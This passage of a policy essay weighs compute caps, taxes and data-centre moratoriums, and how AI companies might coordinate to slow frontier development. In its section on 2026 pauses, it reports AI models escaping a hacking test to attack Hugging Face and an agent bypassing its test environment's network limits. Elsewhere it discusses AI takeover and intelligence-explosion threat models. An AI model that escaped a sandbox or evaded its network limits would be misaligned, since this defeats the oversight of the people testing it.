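Every unit again causes $20 of expected harm, just as every purchase in Kagan's example kills one chicken on average, so the tax is better than a cap. Because nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous, Weitzman's argument supports a compute cap less strongly than it first appears.

I think a better reason to prefer a cap is that demand for compute could change enormously. A company that thinks it is close to building the most valuable technology in history might pay almost any tax, so a rate that slowed growth this year could have little effect next year. The range of possible totals under a tax would then be much wider than 90 to 110.

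A corrective tax also requires the government to put a price on the harm. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that the rate should equal the cost one more unit imposes on other people, and that estimates for catastrophic risks are speculative. They add that companies may treat the tax as a fee and carry on. A legislature that sets a cap also has to guess at the danger, but it doesn't have to put a price on human extinction.

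The last reason applies to treaties. An inspector can count a rival country's chips but can't easily tell whether its government is refunding the tax through subsidies.

### Taxes on tokens, FLOP and electricity

Most proposals for AI taxes are meant to raise money, not to limit compute. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, recommend a tax on the tokens AI companies sell. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would receive revenue too, and a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centre.

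They prefer this to a tax on FLOP. If a company halves the computation behind an answer, its FLOP tax on that answer also halves, even though the answer may replace just as much human work. But they would tax only sales to final consumers, so a company that used its models for its own AI research would pay nothing, and several of the ways compute leads to harm involve that kind of use. They are open to combining the two taxes.

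A tax on electricity would be simple to collect, because utilities already measure how much each data centre uses. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this tax would add about seven cents an hour to a rental price of around $2. An increase of less than 4% would hardly reduce total compute.

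Taxes have a political advantage over permits in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Tax offices already exist, while a new permit regulator would take time to set up. A modest tax could therefore come first and pay for the inspectors who would later enforce a cap.

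### Few owners and two main countries

Europe's carbon market covers roughly ten thousand power stations, factories and other sites, and billions of people add to the world's emissions. AI chips have far fewer owners. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, which rents much of its compute, had access to about 8%.

The distribution among countries is just as uneven. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that China's share of the world's AI compute would stay at around 12%. According to Forethought, Plan A assumes that before its deal the United States has 80%, China 8% and everyone else 12%. These are estimates made for scenarios, and a chip may be owned in one country, located in another and used from a third. Even if the estimates are somewhat wrong, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most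 of the world's compute, whereas the two countries together emit less than half of the world's carbon dioxide.

This makes the no-difference argument much weaker for an AI company than for a driver. If OpenAI halved its compute and nobody else made up the difference, the world total would fall by about 4%. To use the argument, the company would have to predict that rivals would make up the difference.

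Having few contributors makes a cap easier to enforce but may distort trading. In a market with five large buyers, one could buy up spare permits just to stop a rival from training a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. With perhaps ten such runs a year, a regulator could examine each one and decide whether to allow it. Carbon markets exist partly because no official could do that for thousands of polluting sites. The case for permits is stronger for inference and the much larger number of smaller runs, where deciding on each one individually would be impractical.

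### Does each unit do the same harm?

A thousand cars do about a thousand times as much damage to the climate as one car. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company emits it, so companies can safely trade permits.

Unlike the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, the risk added by a training run may depend on whether another company has already built a similar model. The first company to build a more capable model exposes everyone to new risks, and the tenth to build a similar one adds much less. If most of the danger comes from being first, a single price per FLOP charges the followers too much and the leader too little.

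Trading could make this danger worse. Before their trade, Alder and Birch could each do a run of at most 6.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Alder bought all of Birch's permits, it could do a run twice as large, 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, without the regulator issuing any new permits. Christoph wants the market to direct scarce compute to its most valuable uses, but the most valuable use may be the run that creates the most dangerous model. Regulators face a similar problem with poisons such as mercury, because trading emissions permits can concentrate the pollution in one town.

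A regulator could respond by basing the multiplier on how a run's compute compares with that of the largest models so far. Runs below, say, 30% of the record might need no permits, and a run that would exceed the record might need five times the usual number. A separate limit on each run would achieve much the same thing more simply.

The carbon analogy works better for gradual disempowerment and for AI research whose results companies share, because both depend more on total compute. But even in these cases, a FLOP spent replacing a government official doesn't do the same harm as one spent recommending films.

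### Compute that makes people safer

Every tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, however useful the activity that emitted it. Compute does no damage by itself, as Christoph accepts, and some uses of it reduce danger. Companies use it to test their models for dangerous behaviour, and programmers use AI to find flaws in software before criminals do. A cap raises the price of compute for these uses too.

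An auction of compute permits would favour whoever can pay most. Volunteers who maintain free software may protect millions of people, but they earn nothing from it, so an advertising company would outbid them. A government could reserve some permits for safety research and defence, but officials would then have to judge what each project was for, and companies would have an incentive to describe their work as defensive.

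A cap could also change how companies build AI. Forethought argues that a compute shortage would push developers away from very large models that reason in readable text and towards smaller models whose reasoning people can't follow. If that is right, a tight cap might slow AI development but also make AI harder to supervise.

Kokotajlo has instead suggested limiting how companies divide their compute. For example, a company might have to use at least 80% of it to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research and development. This is aimed more directly at the research that could make AI suddenly more capable, and customers would lose little. But the permitted amount of research would still grow with the company's total compute. A company that grew from one million chips to ten million could go from using 200,000 for research to using two million.

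### What people could undo

A government could more safely start with a loose cap and tighten it later if the cap is on compute, because a mistake is in one respect easier to correct there than with carbon. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will stay in the air for centuries, whereas chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, and their owners can switch them off within hours.

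A model remains after the computation that produced it ends, and anyone who has a copy can make more. The discoveries made along the way also remain. A cap on total compute imposed after the training run would be too late to affect either.

The stock of chips can itself become a danger if the rules that restrain its use break down. Forethought compares Plan A to halting a fire at the city gates while filling the city with dry tinder. Under the plan, total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while governments held back improvements in software. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed, the acceleration would be faster than it would have been without the plan by a factor of:

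- 5² = 25 in 2033, so that a year of progress would take about two weeks;
- 5⁴ = 625 in 2040, so that it would take about 14 hours.

Plan A proposes making the new hardware easy to destroy. The United States and China would each put their data centres where the other could bomb them. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the bombing. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return. By then both economies would depend on their data centres, so China might prefer to join the race.

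Forethought therefore leans towards the opposite approach of freezing the supply of hardware and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, but those that started with Plan A would find it very hard to give up chips they already had. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement made a similar suggestion, estimating that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves provide 15 to 30 more years. The LessWrong review expresses less concern about the chips built up under Plan A, because researchers would also know more about how to make AI safe by the time an agreement failed.

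I find Forethought's argument from flexibility persuasive, at least for the first few years. It supports a much tighter cap than Plan A's, applied to chips as well as their use. If companies may own chips they aren't allowed to run, they can start running them all the day the agreement ends.

### The Montreal Protocol

A cap on chips would resemble the Montreal Protocol of 1987 more than a carbon market. Under the protocol, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer. Hundreds of millions of people had refrigerators and spray cans containing these gases, and any of them could have said that one more can of hairspray would make no difference. But only a small number of chemical companies made the gases, five of them in the United States, so governments could limit production without regulating individual users.

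Members of the Montreal Protocol first agreed to cut CFC production by half, and later to end it almost completely. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which reduced leakage. The American government gave domestic CFC producers and importers tradable allowances based on their past business, and from 1990 it also taxed the gases. The world has since phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty controls, and the ozone layer is recovering.

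Chips have an even narrower bottleneck in TSMC and ASML, and inspectors could count them as they left the factory, before anyone could hide them. Production limits would also need to cover ordinary home-computer chips if there were enough of them to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A would consider extending its permits to consumer chips, or redesigning them so they can't train AI, if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

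Cheating would be harder to detect than it was with CFCs. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was still releasing a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. A secret data centre leaves no trace like this in the air, although it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat.

Substitutes also helped the treaty. People wanted refrigeration and hairspray and didn't care which gas was used, so chemical companies could sell them something else. The closest substitute for chips is a better algorithm that gets the same abilities from less compute. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would find and publish one efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and a defender of Plan A replied that the plan includes substantial efforts to slow such research. Unlike a new refrigerant, which made the limit on CFCs easier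 to keep, a much better algorithm would let companies build the dangerous system without breaking the cap.

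## Data-centre moratoriums in New York and the US Congress

In July 2026, New York became the first state to stop issuing certain permits for large data centres, and a bill in Congress would halt their construction nationwide. Each measure would slow the growth of compute where it applies, but neither sets a total for chips or FLOP. No country has yet capped the number of AI chips.

### New York's fifty-megawatt order

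In May 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul told reporters that she wasn't considering an outright moratorium, but two months later she ordered one. She said the scale of the 30 projects awaiting approval had helped convince her, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, though they don't build everything they ask for. That much power would be enough for about nine million homes, based on the estimate in Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) that one gigawatt can power about 750,000.

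Hochul's order of 14 July applies to data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The state's environment department must set aside applications for discretionary permits, which officials are free to refuse, unless it had already declared an application complete (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). The pause ends when another agency finishes reviewing how data centres affect electricity demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. Hochul calls this a one-year pause, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline, so a late review would prolong it.

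Hochul's main reasons were rising electricity bills and the strain on natural resources. The review doesn't cover what the AI systems in the data centres might do.

The order has large gaps. Towns can still issue their own permits, and the state can grant routine ones to anyone who meets the conditions. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as Empire AI, a public computing project that Hochul launched. Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they could bring their projects below 50 megawatts.

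A data centre just below that limit is still large. Fifty megawatts can run about 36,000 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each. At half speed, those chips would take about 16 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. Ten data centres of 49 megawatts on separate sites could run 350,000 H100s, and the order wouldn't delay any of them. Companies already build data centres of about this size. One under construction in Vernon, California, has 49.5 megawatts of secured power, according to *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data* (Saxena, 2026).

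### The wider bills in New York and Maine

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. The bill would stop state permits for one year for data centres of 20 megawatts or more, enough to power about 14,000 H100s. It would also require public hearings, set separate electricity rates for large data centres and make them pay for local benefits such as better drinking water. Unlike the order, it would spare projects already under construction, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

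Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order to the bill. WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) reports that in late November she still had to decide whether to sign the bill. She has until the end of the year. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* says a veto is likely.

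Maine nearly acted first when its legislature voted in April 2026 to bar new data centres of at least 20 megawatts until November 2027. The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, wanted to give officials time to write rules before the industry outgrew them, as she said it had in other states. Maine had only nine data centres at the time, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

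Governor Janet Mills supported a moratorium but vetoed this one because it didn't exempt a $550 million project in Jay, a town that had recently lost its paper mill. The developer promised up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones. Sachs replied that saving one project put every electricity customer, the grid and the environment at risk.

One data centre in Jay might do little harm to the state, and the town badly needed the work. But many towns have lost a mill, and if each could claim an exemption, the moratorium would stop very few data centres. Governor Mills could have answered that few towns had a project so far along. A rule that spared every project under way on a certain date, as New York's bill does for those under construction, would have been fairer than an exemption for one town.

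### The federal bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The bill covers any facility whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any facility that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each take at least 20 kilowatts. These features are typical of buildings full of AI chips, so the definition identifies AI facilities better than New York's does.

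Nobody could build or upgrade such a facility until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government approves AI products before companies release them;
- workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- affected communities can reject a data centre, and those that go ahead get no subsidies and create union jobs.

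Some of these conditions are nearly impossible to meet if read literally. If no reduction in emissions is negligible, as the Dutch Supreme Court held, then no increase is either, and a data centre with a single gas turbine would worsen climate change. In practice, Congress would decide when it had done enough, because the moratorium would end only when a new law expressly ended it. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

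The bill's export ban would probably cover most of the world. The government would have to stop exports of chips and computers for use in large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. That would probably include the European Union, which doesn't require official approval before every AI product goes on sale or guarantee its citizens a share of AI profits.

### How much the sponsors say about catastrophe

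Catastrophic risk is far more prominent in the federal bill than in New York's order. The bill's sponsors announced it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill opens with ten warnings about AI, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Six of the ten are wholly or partly about jobs, and only one concerns a data centre's electricity use. It then lists six calls to regulate or pause AI, including a 2023 open letter that asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

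But the conditions for lifting the moratorium only partly address that risk. Federal officials would have to check that AI products don't threaten "the future of humanity", but only before release. A company could train a dangerous model in an existing data centre and use it internally without federal approval.

When supporters renewed their call on 17 November, some focused on local effects. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke of energy prices, the strained grid, and dirty air and water. Representative Jim McGovern accused the White House of neglecting its responsibilities on AI. After the midterm elections two weeks earlier, Sanders had combined all the reasons for a moratorium in a post accusing technology companies of "wrecking the environment, gutting jobs and threatening humanity's future",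 which MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* quotes.

The House version had nine co-sponsors in June, all Democrats. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, also called for a national moratorium that month. But *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported little support for one in early July. The elections improved a moratorium's prospects somewhat. Democrats won both chambers, and voters in 40 places across ten states voted on local restrictions and approved nearly all of them, according to preliminary results. But the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, four fewer than they need to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, who wants more data centres, could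 veto it.

### What a moratorium does to total compute

A moratorium limits growth but doesn't restrict existing capacity. Companies in New York can keep running every chip they have, switch chips from serving customers to training, and get more from them with better algorithms. The order also doesn't cover data centres below 50 megawatts, even if their owners replace old chips with faster ones.

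It could still keep many chips out of the state. If developers built all 12 gigawatts they have asked for and filled the buildings with H100s, New York would have about 8.6 million, more than two-fifths of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The real number would be much smaller, because many requests never lead to a finished data centre. In Texas, companies have asked for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record electricity demand.

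The federal bill would come much closer to freezing total compute, since a few American companies own most of the world's AI chips. It also forbids upgrades, but it doesn't say whether installing newer chips counts as one, and that could matter more than the ban on new buildings. If it does count, the American stock of chips would shrink as old ones wore out. Otherwise, companies could keep adding compute in their existing data centres.

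A limit in megawatts also becomes a weaker limit on compute as chips improve. If the next generation of chips does twice as much work per watt, a 50-megawatt data centre will hold twice as much compute. The grid will still have to supply 50 megawatts, so a power limit is a reasonable measure of the burden on the grid, but it is a poor measure of the risk from AI.

### A shared grid and a shared river

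Data centres on the same grid can harm their neighbours much as herders on a shared pasture do. Suppose a region has enough spare electricity for five data centres, and a sixth requires $600 million of new power lines and generators. If every customer pays in proportion to use, and the sixth data centre uses 5% of the region's electricity, its owner pays $30 million and everyone else pays $570 million. The owner can truthfully say that each of the first five took just as much of the spare capacity. Similarly, ten data centres may together leave too little water in a river for farms and fish in a dry summer, even if each takes too little to matter by itself.

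These harms justify a state moratorium more directly than a global risk does. Engineers can measure a grid's spare capacity and a river's flow, whereas nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous. The state also protects its own residents even if the developers go elsewhere. Suppose the pause stops 1,000 megawatts of data centres in New York:

| Share built elsewhere instead | Demand New York's grid avoids | Demand the world avoids |
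|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 80% | 1,000 MW | 200 MW |
| All | 1,000 MW | 0 MW |

If all the projects move out of New York, the order still does what Hochul wanted, but it does nothing about a danger that depends on the world's total compute. The local benefit is smaller if a project moves to a neighbouring state that shares a river or trades electricity with New York.

The local case for a moratorium is also limited, because less drastic remedies may be enough. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, proposes making data centres of 100 megawatts or more pay the full extra cost of their electricity. In the example above, the owner would then pay $600 million instead of $30 million, and neighbours' bills wouldn't rise. Hochul likewise wants data centres to bring their own power or pay a premium, and her administration suggests that each should provide $1 million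 in local benefits per megawatt. These rules could remove most of the local case for a moratorium without reducing compute, since a data centre that recycles its water and runs on its own solar farm can train the same models.

A temporary pause is easier to defend on these grounds. A data centre will use power for many years, so it makes sense to settle who pays before approving 30 of them. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent in the November election, asked what she had been doing for the previous four years if she needed time to work out a policy. His criticism of the delay is fair, but it doesn't justify approving the projects without a policy.

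### Whether projects move elsewhere

Critics expect New York's order to send data centres elsewhere. AlleyWatch's *New York Just Declared War on the Future* (2026) predicts that every gigawatt New York refuses will go to Virginia, Texas, Georgia or overseas, and that the state will lose the jobs and taxes. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, told Reuters that investment would probably leave the state. Jay Neveloff, a property lawyer quoted in Coen's *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), argued that nobody can stop this market and that any state that tries will be left behind. Hochul answers that she supports technology and wants New York to be "the first to get it right".

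All three critics were making predictions in the weeks around the order, not reporting projects that had moved. At least one large developer has stayed. Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* reports that in December, Stream Data Centers still wanted to build a 500-megawatt data centre in western New York, near the historic homeland of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. One case shows little about companies that quietly chose another state. A better test would compare new applications in other states before and after July, but demand was rising almost everywhere, and less than five months have passed.

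Texas, an obvious destination, soon introduced its own pause. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the grid, and the grid operator stopped approving connections for those of 75 megawatts or more. In September, Abbott also halted their environmental permits. The permits resumed in mid-November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that the pause on connections had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised an immediate moratorium when she takes office in January.

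At least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium in October, which weakens the argument that projects will move elsewhere. Leakage may even lead more states to adopt restrictions, because each state that blocks data centres sends more developers to the rest, whose residents then have more reason to object. Developers could avoid all of these state restrictions by building on federal land. According to ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*, a government survey found that an area of Interior Department land nearly the size of Montana might suit data centres. Several Democrats have proposed bills to keep them off it.

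A national moratorium would stop developers from avoiding a ban by moving to another state, but they could still build abroad. The federal bill's export ban is meant to prevent that, and it makes the bill a more serious limit on world compute than any state's pause. The ban would work only as far as American law can control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells to foreign customers. China could also keep building with its own chips. A freeze in America alone might therefore change who owns the most compute more than it changed the total. Two of the company leaders whom the bill quotes in its support, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said they would back a slowdown if other countries joined it.

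## AI companies that would slow down if the others did

Amodei and Hassabis made their support depend on other countries, but companies also make their support depend on one another. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes each company as able to slow its own work but not that of the others. A company that paused alone could lose years of progress without making the world safer. This is the replaceability argument, the version of the no-difference argument that competitors make when they expect others to replace them.

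Amodei (2026) also makes the bolder claim, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that a careful company's presence can make AI less risky overall, because rivals copy its safety methods and compete for employees who care about them.

### Five companies with a one per cent risk each

Suppose five companies build the most capable models, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

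1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If one company leaves and the other four carry on as before, it falls to:

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

But if the other four take up its share of the work, each of them now has a 1.25% chance, and the total is back where it started:

1 − 0.9875⁴ ≈ 4.9%

If the company leaves and nobody takes up its share, the yearly risk falls by almost one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, staying adds about 77 million expected deaths a year. The company then has a very strong reason to stop, and only benefits on a similar scale could justify staying.

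When the other companies take up all of a departing company's share, its leaving doesn't reduce the risk, so a duty to leave would need some other basis. The company may still have a duty to organise joint action, because the five companies together could remove the whole 4.9%.

The argument works only if rivals would take up nearly all of the share a company gives up, so it isn't enough for the company to predict that they would grow. If they took up nine-tenths of it, the total risk would fall by only about 0.09 percentage points, but that would still mean seven million fewer expected deaths.

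Amodei's bolder claim matches a different calculation. Suppose the company's customers and engineers go to less careful rivals if it leaves, and the chance for each of the four rises to 1.5%. The total is then 5.9%, so the company ought to stay. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, which is a good reason to let outsiders judge whether it is.

The example also assumes that every company adds a risk of its own. If the danger comes only from the most capable model, the company in fourth place could leave without reducing the danger. The leader's departure would delay the danger until the next company caught up.

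### An experiment on people who are not decisive

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when they expect others to do the harm anyway. They offered people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each for agreeing to the gassing of a healthy young mouse, after showing them a video of the procedure. (Laboratories had bred the mice but couldn't use them, and would otherwise have killed them all. The participants learned this only afterwards.)

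Of the 124 people who each decided about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person who agreed to the killing received €10, and one person's agreement was enough to kill all eight of the group's mice. In these groups, 58.6% took the money, and every mouse died.

The researchers also asked group members how likely the other seven were to all refuse. People who thought it less likely took the money more often. About half put the chance above 10%, which was much too high. If 41.4% of people refuse, the chance that all seven others refuse is 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%.

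A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People could keep €10 or give the charity €15. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3% kept it, and no group donated anything. When the groups played again, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people who decided alone.

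No charity group had more than six people willing to give, so nobody could have saved the donation by changing only their own choice. Each person who kept the money could truthfully make the replaceability argument, that their choice made no difference, because enough of the others had also chosen selfishly. Yet if all eight had given, the charity would have received €120, and they would have given up only €80 between them.

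About 18% of those who were certain that they couldn't save the mice still refused the money. But the participants couldn't talk to one another or make an agreement, whereas the heads of AI companies can at least talk. The rule that one person was enough also makes the experiment a better match for a danger that any single company could create than for one that grows with total compute.

### Letters, essays and pauses in 2026

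In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures at one count. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development (deliberately slowing it without stopping it altogether), but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

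Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how much the signers disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning ahead to panicking in a crisis. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

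Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had already slowed down. For two weeks, it had stopped using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, to train models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

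OpenAI again paused training of its newest models in September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an agent had bypassed the network restrictions of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would start a new run instead of resuming the old one. Anthropic, after incidents of its own, suspended non-essential training in some environments and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

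These pauses show that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, at least briefly. But OpenAI was dealing with a risk from its own models, and it kept ChatGPT running. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much it gave up. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports suspicions that companies could use safety to explain away a disappointing training run.

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said it would also admit such evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes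 Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but thought companies were more likely to withhold new abilities from the public than to slow their research.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It sets no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI.

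In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development and regulate the pace of frontier AI development. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Whether willingness is enough

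If five companies would each slow down provided the others did, but each waits for another to begin, all five will keep racing. So being willing to slow down isn't enough to fulfil a company's duty to organise, just as it isn't enough for a herder to be willing to keep to a grazing agreement if he never calls a meeting.

A company could do more by making an offer that its rivals can accept. It would have to state how much it would slow down, which rivals would have to join and who would check compliance. Embedded evaluators would do the checking, and Anthropic has begun admitting them without waiting for anyone else. Admitting evaluators, the employees' letter and Amodei's outline of a law all count as the kind of organising Johnson recommends.

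The companies that say they would slow down if the others did are also investing heavily in more computing power. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and many of the commitments run for years. A company with such commitments may be sincere about slowing down, but it will find it harder to keep its word.

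Kahn's duty of restraint, which she proposes as a stopgap for urgent cases, may require more than organising. Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Laws and treaties often take longer. If he believes the warning, Kahn's view implies that Anthropic should already avoid the work most likely to lead to such a swarm, whatever its rivals have agreed. Amodei could answer that rivals would do the same work less carefully, but he would need evidence that they would replace nearly all of it.

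### A cap on the share of compute for research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for companies to check whether the others are slowing down.

1. Each company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip and the hours used.
2. It sorts the jobs into those that help make AI more capable and those that don't, and converts different chips into a common unit.
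3. It publishes the share of compute that went to each use.
4. An independent auditor verifies the figures.

The companies would then limit the share that goes to capabilities research, much as Kokotajlo suggested. This includes training stronger models, producing data for them and testing new methods. One illustration of the change looks like this:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
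| Capabilities research, including customer conversations reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

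The delay might be about that long because growth in total compute would offset the cut. Reducing research's share of compute from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If a company's total compute triples every year, 15% of it will equal today's 66% after about 16 months, since 3^1.35 ≈ 4.4. A cap on the share therefore slows research most in its first year.

The proposal suits companies that would slow down if the others did. If the figures were published and audited, a company could see whether its rivals had kept their word, and could speed up again if they hadn't. It would also have more compute for paying customers, so slowing down would cost it less than a complete halt.

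The figures depend on how auditors classify the work. Research that helps people understand a model may also help them improve it, and Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest on the proposal's website publishing the figures every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company doesn't count as capabilities research. They think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%.

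### What one company's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates what happens when only one company slows down. In the model, three companies race from an AI that automates software engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have. If each company puts half its compute into capabilities research, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions that Gan takes from an AI Futures Project scenario, not forecasts.

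A company that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger, but bears the full cost of its delay and may lose the prize. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risk over the whole race, so that a total of 1.39 corresponds to the 75% chance. A racing company accepts another month's delay only if a month's delay by all three would cut this total by at least:

3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 ≈ 0.083

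The 0.0025 is the cost of waiting a month longer for future profits. It is multiplied by three because a company that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger. The 0.075 reflects the company's lower chance of winning the prize. If a common rule slows all three companies equally, their chances of winning don't change, so another month is worthwhile if it cuts the danger by just 0.0025.

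| | Compute for capabilities research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% each | 75% |
| One almost stops, and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% each | 47% |
| The best common rule for the companies | 0.06% each | 6% |

One company that slows down on its own lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, only 27% of what the best common rule would achieve. That is still a large reduction, so in this model a company can't say that slowing down alone makes no difference. The other two companies slow down as well instead of taking its place. If they had kept their old pace, the risk would have been about 61%.

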